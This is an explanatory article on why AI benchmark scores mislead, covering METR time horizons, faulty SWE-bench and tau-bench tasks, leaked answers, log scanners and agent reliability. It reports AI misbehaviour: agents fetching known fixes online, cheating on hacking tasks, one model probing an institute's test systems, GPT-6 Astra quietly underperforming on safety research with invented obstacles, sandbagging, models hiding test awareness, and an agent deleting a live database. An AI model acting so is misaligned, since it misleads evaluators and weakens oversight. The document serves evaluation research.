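Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is how long the task takes a person. The software finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

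For example, take a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is close to METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The curve gives it an 82% chance on a one-hour task, 60% on a six-hour task, 50% at 12 hours and 40% at 24. Its horizon is therefore 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but only h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes, if it needs to succeed 80% of the time.

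A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows it. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of a newcomer's work on software tasks with clear instructions.

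A few failures on very short tasks can lengthen a model's estimated time horizon. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so unexpected failures flatten the whole curve, which raises it at the long end. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested this by counting Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

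### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. It also moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect. METR re-estimated these models, among others, with the new suite (horizons in minutes):

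| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All seven models ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the earlier one on the old tasks, but about 3% longer on the new ones. Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress since 2023 also looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

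Another benchmark can give a much longer horizon for the same models. Early in 2026, horizon estimates from WeirdML, which has models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, doubled about every five months but were almost four times METR's. Human time is a good measure of difficulty only if people and models find the same things hard. If a person spends most of a task getting to know an unfamiliar kind of data, and a model can do that in a few seconds, the model will appear to have a very long horizon. A suite with fewer such tasks will give a shorter horizon, and neither estimate is the model's true horizon.

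A few tasks can change a benchmark's result considerably. When METR left out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks that involve optimisation, which this model is especially good at. METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised these tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them.

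*How to game the METR plot* suggests that a shortage of tasks may also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed everything in the two-to-four-hour range. There were only six tasks of that length, mostly hacking contests, and developers were then wary of teaching models to hack. If this explanation is right, that caution lowered the model's score for general ability, and a developer could raise its model's score by training on such contests.

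The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are, and METR's rough correction would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, includes the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages ignore, and finds horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. It is reasonable to rely more on METR's growth rate than on its horizon for any single model.

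### Running out of tasks

By March 2026 METR's suite was becoming saturated. It had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrained the curve for the longest tasks, the range the best models had reached. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Timing three people on a 30-hour task takes 90 hours of skilled work, and some of them may not finish. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If horizons double every four months or so, a new set of long tasks will soon be too short to measure the newest models, too.

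Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the suite is saturated only at the 50% success level and has plenty of room left if the test demands 80% or 95%. He is right that a buyer usually cares more about reliability, but higher levels are harder to measure. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

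According to Newsroom America, METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities were getting harder to measure. METR's own staff had to mark some of the open-ended work, which loses much of the speed and consistency of an automated benchmark. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

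### What a narrow benchmark is good for

A narrow benchmark can still fully support a limited claim, such as "this system fixed 70% of 484 reported bugs in 12 Python projects, under this protocol". The problem comes when somebody shortens that to "this system can do 70% of a programmer's job".

A narrow benchmark can also rank systems correctly without measuring how far apart they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying skill, but that a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. METR's seven models, for example, kept their order while the gaps between them changed. The ranking applies only to the skill tested, as the two models with different safety records show.

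Comparisons over time need fixed tasks. If a developer's models score 60% on last year's items and 70% on this year's, nobody can tell whether the models improved or the items got easier. Revising a benchmark makes new scores incomparable with old ones unless evaluators rerun the older models, which may not be possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

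Fixed tasks eventually saturate and become familiar to developers, so the evaluator has to replace them. The best time is while the old set still distinguishes between the leading models and companies still offer those models. The evaluator can then run both sets on the same models and see how much of any change in scores comes from the tasks.

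## Ways a score can be wrong: faulty tasks, leaked answers, shortcuts and test awareness

Even if the refund manager's test now has the right mix of customers, some entitled to a refund and some not, the score can be wrong because of problems with individual items. The answer key may contradict the returns policy, so the agent loses a point for a correct decision. The test cases may have appeared in the agent's training data, or the agent may score well without handling the customer properly.

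An exact rerun of the test won't expose most of these faults, because they come from the items, the model or the protocol, which all stay the same.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | What an exact rerun would show |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task: the instructions, environment or scorer is wrong | Lower if the scorer rejects good answers, higher if it accepts bad ones | The same error |
| Contamination: the answers were in the training data, or the agent could look them up | Higher | The same high score, unless the answers have gone offline |
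| Reward hacking: the system takes a shortcut that the test's authors did not intend | Higher | A similar score, though the shortcuts may turn up in different runs |
| Refusal or reduced effort | Lower | A similar low score |
| Evaluation awareness: the model recognises, or appears to recognise, a test | Lower on some tests of ability, higher on some tests of good behaviour | The same behavior, because the rerun is also a test |

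### Faulty tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

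They judged 59.4% of the 138 items to be faulty. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One item's tests require a function with a particular name, so a patch that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One human fix had dealt with three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the item described only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

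That makes about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the full benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. The true share may be higher, because the engineers looked only at items that a strong model tended to fail, which would rarely include items with weak tests that let bad patches through.

Knowing the number of faulty items isn't enough to correct a published score. Suppose a model solves 405 of 500 items (81%) and an evaluator removes 82 faulty ones. If the model failed all 82, its corrected score is 405 out of 418, or 97%. If it passed all 82, its corrected score is 323 out of 418, or 77%. The evaluator needs the model's result on each faulty item to calculate the corrected score.

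OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Over eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and reported the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The audit began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis.

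The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. The two reviews agreed about the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had let through.

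The model with the best pass rate passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or 587. The engineers considered all but 482 of the tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for about 69 of these. The model may also have sometimes guessed a requirement that the instructions left out, or already known the answer.

Customer-service benchmarks have similar problems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline version of tau-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change or refund bookings under a written policy. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, a sign that the scorer may be marking correct behavior as wrong. Language models then judged each run without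 seeing its recorded result, and the researchers checked those judgments by hand.

Researchers found faults in 25 of a benchmark's 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy given to the agent, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks an agent could be expected to solve five times in a row was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks, which implies a share below 2% on the faulty tasks alone.

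Removing tasks that agents fail will raise the average score on any benchmark, including a sound one, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The evidence that they were faulty comes from the check by hand and from another group, which had independently reported many of the same faults.

### Answers in the training data

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option that the problem report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the option's name and the approximate software version that introduced it, which suggests that the model had seen the release notes or the fix during training.

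To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item. GPT-5 knew the human fix and had 15 turns to try different approaches. Another model rated how much new, task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away, and its staff read the examples they published. All three models could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one item when told nothing about it except its reference number.

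If a model recites a benchmark item, the item was almost certainly in its training data. It is harder to tell how many points the exposure added, since the model might have solved the problem without it. Failure to recite an item doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data, because the model may have learned something useful from it without memorizing it.

OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them, because they knew what the underspecified tests required. A task that unfairly fails most models can therefore be easy for a model that remembers the fix. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a benchmark with both can produce a plausible score by accident.

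OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro and found less contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. This makes memorization a weaker explanation for why the best models pass some broken tasks, at least for the models OpenAI had probed by then.

Once a developer has trained a model on the items, no change to the protocol can undo this kind of contamination. The evaluator has to use items the model can't have seen.

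### Answers found during the test

An agent with internet access can look up a benchmark's answers, even when the benchmark is newer than the model. Checking the dates of the training data is therefore not enough to rule out leaked answers.

When CAISI reviewed its own test logs in 2025, it found that o3 and GPT-5 had sometimes solved hacking challenges by finding published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice looked up a later version of the software, which contained the fix. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI did not know that other evaluators were running the benchmark offline until it read their published logs.

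Those cases were too few to affect the scores much, but the effect has been far larger with newer models. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own models. Its author, Jain, had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor, which was not told which runs had passed, concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from project history left in the test environment.

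Jain then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to an approved list of sites for installing software. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Looking up answers raised the model's score by less than the 63% figure suggests. The original score of 87.1% is about 637 tasks, and the model had looked up the answers to roughly 400 of them. Counting all of those as failures would lower the score to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% when it was rerun with the answers out of reach. It could therefore solve most of those 400 tasks without looking up the answers, although it may have remembered some of the fixes from training.

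Blocking access to the answers also changed the models' ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests other programming languages, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% with open access but lost by 71.6% to 76.1% without it. An evaluator who published only the open-access scores would have reported a lead for Composer 2.5 that came from known fixes.

Cursor has a reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks, because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But its finding is more believable because its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The size of the drop isn't fixed for each model. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the agent to keep working. OpenAI's models generally had smaller drops than the newest Claude models.

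Blocking the internet keeps agents from copying answers from it, but also from reading documentation, as programmers normally do. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but for hacking tests it allows agents to install software and visit approved sites. Epoch AI's rule of no network access for SWE-bench Verified is simpler to repeat, but it means the benchmark tests programming without the web.

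### Shortcuts

Besides looking up answers, models can take shortcuts that exploit the scorer. A model may write code that produces the values the tests look for without fixing the underlying bug, or it may get a target computer into the state the scorer checks for without using the intended weakness. CAISI judges such cases by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. It notes that loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair by penalising those that follow the spirit of the instructions.

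In CAISI's logs, models often tried shortcuts but rarely succeeded. Of five models run on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, only o4-mini passed any by writing code around the tests, and it did so on five. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret answer, and none guessed right.

One way to measure how often models take shortcuts is to give them tasks that can't be solved honestly, so that any pass must come from a shortcut. To do this, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. They found that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more often.

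Britain's AI Security Institute found no such trend. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with explicit limits. All five models tried to break the rules in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute thinks this behavior depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on the model's capability. That would fit Jain's finding that recent Claude models and recent OpenAI models differ.

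A configuration mistake made one of the institute's tasks impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Ordinarily, a faulty task like this would only have lowered a score.

Shortcuts can greatly inflate time-horizon estimates, which are sensitive to a few successes on the longest tasks. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that it fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had reward-hacked some tasks and METR discounted those successes.

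With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a single correction. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
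| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task properly, which Jain's rerun suggests is often false. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have, but the run itself contains no evidence of that. Leaving the cheating runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon. The resulting interval extends from under two working days to more than five working years.

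METR usually counts the runs as failures, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks, as Jain did, would be a better correction, but it takes time and the model may find new loopholes.

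### Refusals and reduced effort

A model's safeguards can make its score understate its ability. If a model declines to answer a chemistry question because it sounds dangerous, most scorers will mark the answer wrong. In independent tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that across several benchmarks the model ranked at or near the top when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions in its place, and dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

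Both rankings are useful. The combined score matters to a customer who will get the older model's answer whenever the new one refuses. But neither ranking reliably shows what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. The evaluator should at least report how many items the new model refused.

Some refusals are harder to spot, because an agent may stop halfway through a task or do something irrelevant without saying that it objects. Its log then looks much like that of an agent that couldn't do the task.

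In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had noticed in August that it added unnecessary preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

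ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how OpenAI looked for the cause by removing groups of runs:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning stated an intention to hold back help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where the reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

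Open refusals explain only a small part of the gap, and stated plans to hold back explain even less. Most of it lies in runs where the model briefly expressed a doubt and then carried on. The gap also grew by half when OpenAI told the model to be careful. Both findings are consistent with excessive caution. But the runs with doubts may differ in other ways, such as containing more disturbing material, so the last row doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work.

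OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, but it couldn't rule out motives that did not appear in the model's reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the gap had grown from almost nothing. ITHome reports that, in certain tests, one of the scorers used in that training gave relatively favourable marks for quietly doing less. OpenAI could not establish whether this scorer caused the gap to grow.

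An evaluator who had only the safety version of the tasks would have concluded that Astra could do about 10% of the work, and repeating the test would have supported that conclusion. Reading the logs might not have helped much either. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account that most of the sessions that first worried its staff contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that its automated monitors did not flag them. The paired tasks revealed the problem because the two versions differed in a way that should not have affected performance.

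### Test awareness

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looks for it by giving a model a reason to do badly. In its 2026 test, GPT-5.5 had information suggesting that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability being tested or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly 100% of the time on two sets of questions and 99.6% of the time on a third.

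Apollo then read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the runs where the model had a reason to do badly, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. Apollo needed to attach consequences to a high score for the test to work, but those consequences probably also revealed that it was a test.

The result does show that GPT-5.5 did not reliably lower its scores when told that high scores would have bad consequences. This finding does not depend entirely on the runs where the model suspected a test. If the 52% applies to the third set of questions, and every wrong answer there came from runs where it did not suspect one, the model was still right more than 99% of the time in those runs. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the earlier GPT-5 did underperform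 to avoid losing capabilities, so Apollo's method can detect sandbagging and not every model passes the test.

The test can't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat. A model that recognises a test for sandbagging has a good reason to answer correctly, whatever it would do otherwise. The other 48% of runs don't resolve this question, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

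That makes changes in stated awareness hard to interpret. When it fell in GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo warned that this wasn't clearly an improvement and, in a passage quoted by Forkast, said the awareness might only be "less visible to evaluators". Stated awareness was much higher in GPT-6 Astra than in Sol, and Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that Apollo thought this weakened the evidence from its tests. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that signs of awareness had increased again.

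Test awareness can also affect ordinary coding tests, where nobody has given the model a reason to do badly. In one of Jain's runs, an agent could not reproduce an old bug because the test computer had a newer version of the software. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix.

### Reading the logs

Evaluators can find many of these faults only in the *log* (or transcript), the record of what the system received, wrote and did during a run. Britain's AI Security Institute has people review the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. Manual review is slow when a run can take thousands of steps, so evaluators increasingly use *scanners*, programs that search logs for a particular pattern. Many of these are language models.

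*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the British and American institutes, METR and others, describes the usual way to build a scanner. People first read a sample of logs, including odd ones such as successes that took suspiciously few steps. They then write precise definitions of what the scanner should flag, run it on a few logs, read its mistakes and revise the definitions.

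Their example is a scanner for refusals on hacking tasks where a model had scored unexpectedly low. A keyword search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed many, because models refuse in different ways. The researchers switched to a language model that graded each run on a four-level scale, from no refusal to persistent refusal. At first, this grader sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the run.

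The next step is to compare the scanner with people, who ideally label a separate set of logs without seeing its results. If a scanner flags 20 of 500 runs as cheating and people confirm 16 of them, its *precision* is 80%. Suppose people then read 50 of the 480 runs it did not flag and find one more case. If that sample is typical, there are about ten cases in the 480, so the scanner caught 16 of roughly 26, a *recall* of about 60%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single missed case.

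Evaluators often check a scanner's precision and neglect its recall. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the team checked by hand a sample of the logs its scanner had flagged, which measures precision alone. The scanner was still useful, because it revealed that a scaffold supplied with tau-bench included actual test items among its worked examples, though only after the team had finished evaluating the agent.

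To estimate how often its cheating monitor misses cases, UK AISI tested it on examples that people had found. This estimate will be too low if people and the monitor tend to miss the same subtle cases, and the institute describes its rates as lower bounds. It also asked the models directly, but they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

CAISI found that its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms when they had the intended solution to each task. It also combines the verdicts of several reviewers and uses their disagreements to find unclear definitions. Some of the confusion came from CAISI's own instructions to agents. On one hacking benchmark, it had told agents not to look up further information about a weakness, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. Rewriting the rules also reduced false alarms.

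Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a shortcut before counting them, and then how to treat the runs that contain one. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated those runs, a choice it would have faced even with a perfect scanner.

Kirgis and colleagues defend using language models to check language models against the objection that this only moves the problem up a level. They argue that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, and that reading a few logs closely teaches an evaluator more than extra runs would. Their argument seems right for blatant cases, such as an agent that downloads the answer, but is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra, whose logs often contained nothing obvious to find.

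Reading the logs can also uncover failures that the score was not designed to count. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 sound tau-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy, and used a language model to find the runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

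## From test results to real use

Even if the refund manager's test has passed every check so far and the 74% is a sound score, it can still give her the wrong idea of what will happen in the shop. Conditions there differ from those of the test, and her staff may judge the agent's work more strictly than the scorer did. The 74% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent fails with the same kinds of customer every time or with anyone at random, or how much each failure costs.

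### Patches that pass the tests

Programming offers a good way to measure the effect of different conditions, because a benchmark's scorer and a software project's maintainers can judge the same patch. Maintainers run the project and decide which patches to *merge*, or add to its code. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI models. They reviewed them as they would any other patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

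Maintainers accepted the models' patches at a rate about 24 percentage points below the models' automatic scores. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Both figures include a correction, because maintainers also reject work by people. METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model that did as well as the human patches would score 100%. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 58 of 100 items and satisfy the maintainers on 23, which is close to the study's average, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 34%, which reduces the gap to 24 points.

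This correction is rough. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its calculations. That error alone would put the corrected gap in the example anywhere from 16 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the correction too small. On the other hand, METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

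Some patches' only problems were poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others did not fix the bug, or broke other code, so the benchmark's tests had passed incorrect patches.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the problems. The study therefore shows how much an automatic score can overstate the amount of finished work under one scaffold, on small fixes averaging about 17 lines. The gap also showed signs of widening each year, but the trend was not statistically significant among models that had been the best available when they came out.

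The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Other tests of real work suggest a gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

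The quality of AI work is nevertheless rising quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was judged at least as good as a human's on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Some of that gain may come from the newer models' stronger scaffolds.

### Two agents that both score 70%

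Suppose the test conditions match real use exactly and two agents both score 70%. Agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Over five attempts at each task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | 99.8% |

The 17% is the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, 0.7⁵, and the 99.8% is the chance of succeeding on at least one of them, 1 − 0.3⁵.

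If agent A always fails with customers who paid by gift card or returned two orders in one parcel, the refund manager can send those customers to staff and let the agent handle the others. Agent B can fail with any kind of customer, so staff would have to check every decision, or the retailer would have to accept that three in ten are wrong.

Agent B is the better choice when someone can easily tell whether an attempt succeeded, as a programmer with a reliable set of tests can. The refund manager has no easy way to tell, and Agent B could give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

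Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. If an agent solves a task in a proportion p of its runs, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The researchers average this over all tasks. Agent A scores 1, because p is always 0 or 1. Agent B scores 0.4², or 0.16. (With only five runs per task, chance would raise agent B's measured score to about 0.33 on average, because a few runs often come out more alike than the true probability implies.)

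Real agents fall between the two. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists 12 agents with outcome consistencies from 0.52 to 0.72 on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks. Consistency didn't follow accuracy. An agent that got 74.7% of the tasks right and one that got 22.0% right both had a consistency of 0.64, and the least accurate agent, with 20.0% right, had the highest consistency, 0.72. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent on it, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

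### Four kinds of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in that study. The measures fall into four groups, which the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), an early account of the results, covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The study's final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from tau-bench that another team had checked for errors.

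| Group | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost | Agents often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others; smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random | Most agents coped with broken tools and new formats, but rewording still hurt some models badly |
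| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was after finishing a task | Newer models' confidence was closer to their real success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
| Severity of failures | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; on tau-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund |

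The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into one reliability score, which rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The final version includes 2026 models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its conclusion is much the same. Recent models improved most clearly in their confidence estimates and in following rules.

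New agents can fail less often than old ones without scoring higher on consistency, because the researchers designed the consistency measures to be separate from accuracy. An agent that improves from 30% to 75% accuracy without becoming more consistent is far more useful, but its consistency score does not reflect that. The finding does show that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater consistency. However, it rests on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

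Predictability needs two separate measures. Suppose a refund agent reports 70% confidence in each of 100 decisions, and 70 turn out to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the actual success rate, but it doesn't help a manager find the 30 wrong decisions. Finding them requires *discrimination*, meaning that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent with good discrimination could handle the cases it is most confident about and pass the rest to staff, even if its percentages were too high overall.

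Grading errors distort calibration more than any other reliability measure. If an agent is 90% confident about each of ten tasks and solves nine, it is well calibrated. If the answer key is wrong for three of those nine, the agent appears to solve only six and looks badly overconfident. Grading errors affect consistency much less, because the faulty key marks the same answer wrong in every run. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set of 50 airline tasks in tau-bench with the 26 checked ones. Predictability was better on the checked tasks for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness were not reliably better.

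Averages are least helpful for severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Their safety score is

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average harm when it does)

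Harm counts as 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose one refund agent commits low-severity violations, such as skipping a courtesy message that the policy requires, with 8 in 100 customers. Another commits high-severity violations, such as giving customers' addresses to strangers, with 2 in 100. Both score 0.98 on safety, though few managers would consider them equally safe. The researchers keep safety out of the overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. This example suggests that the separate safety score can hide them too, so a deployer should look at the worst violations individually.

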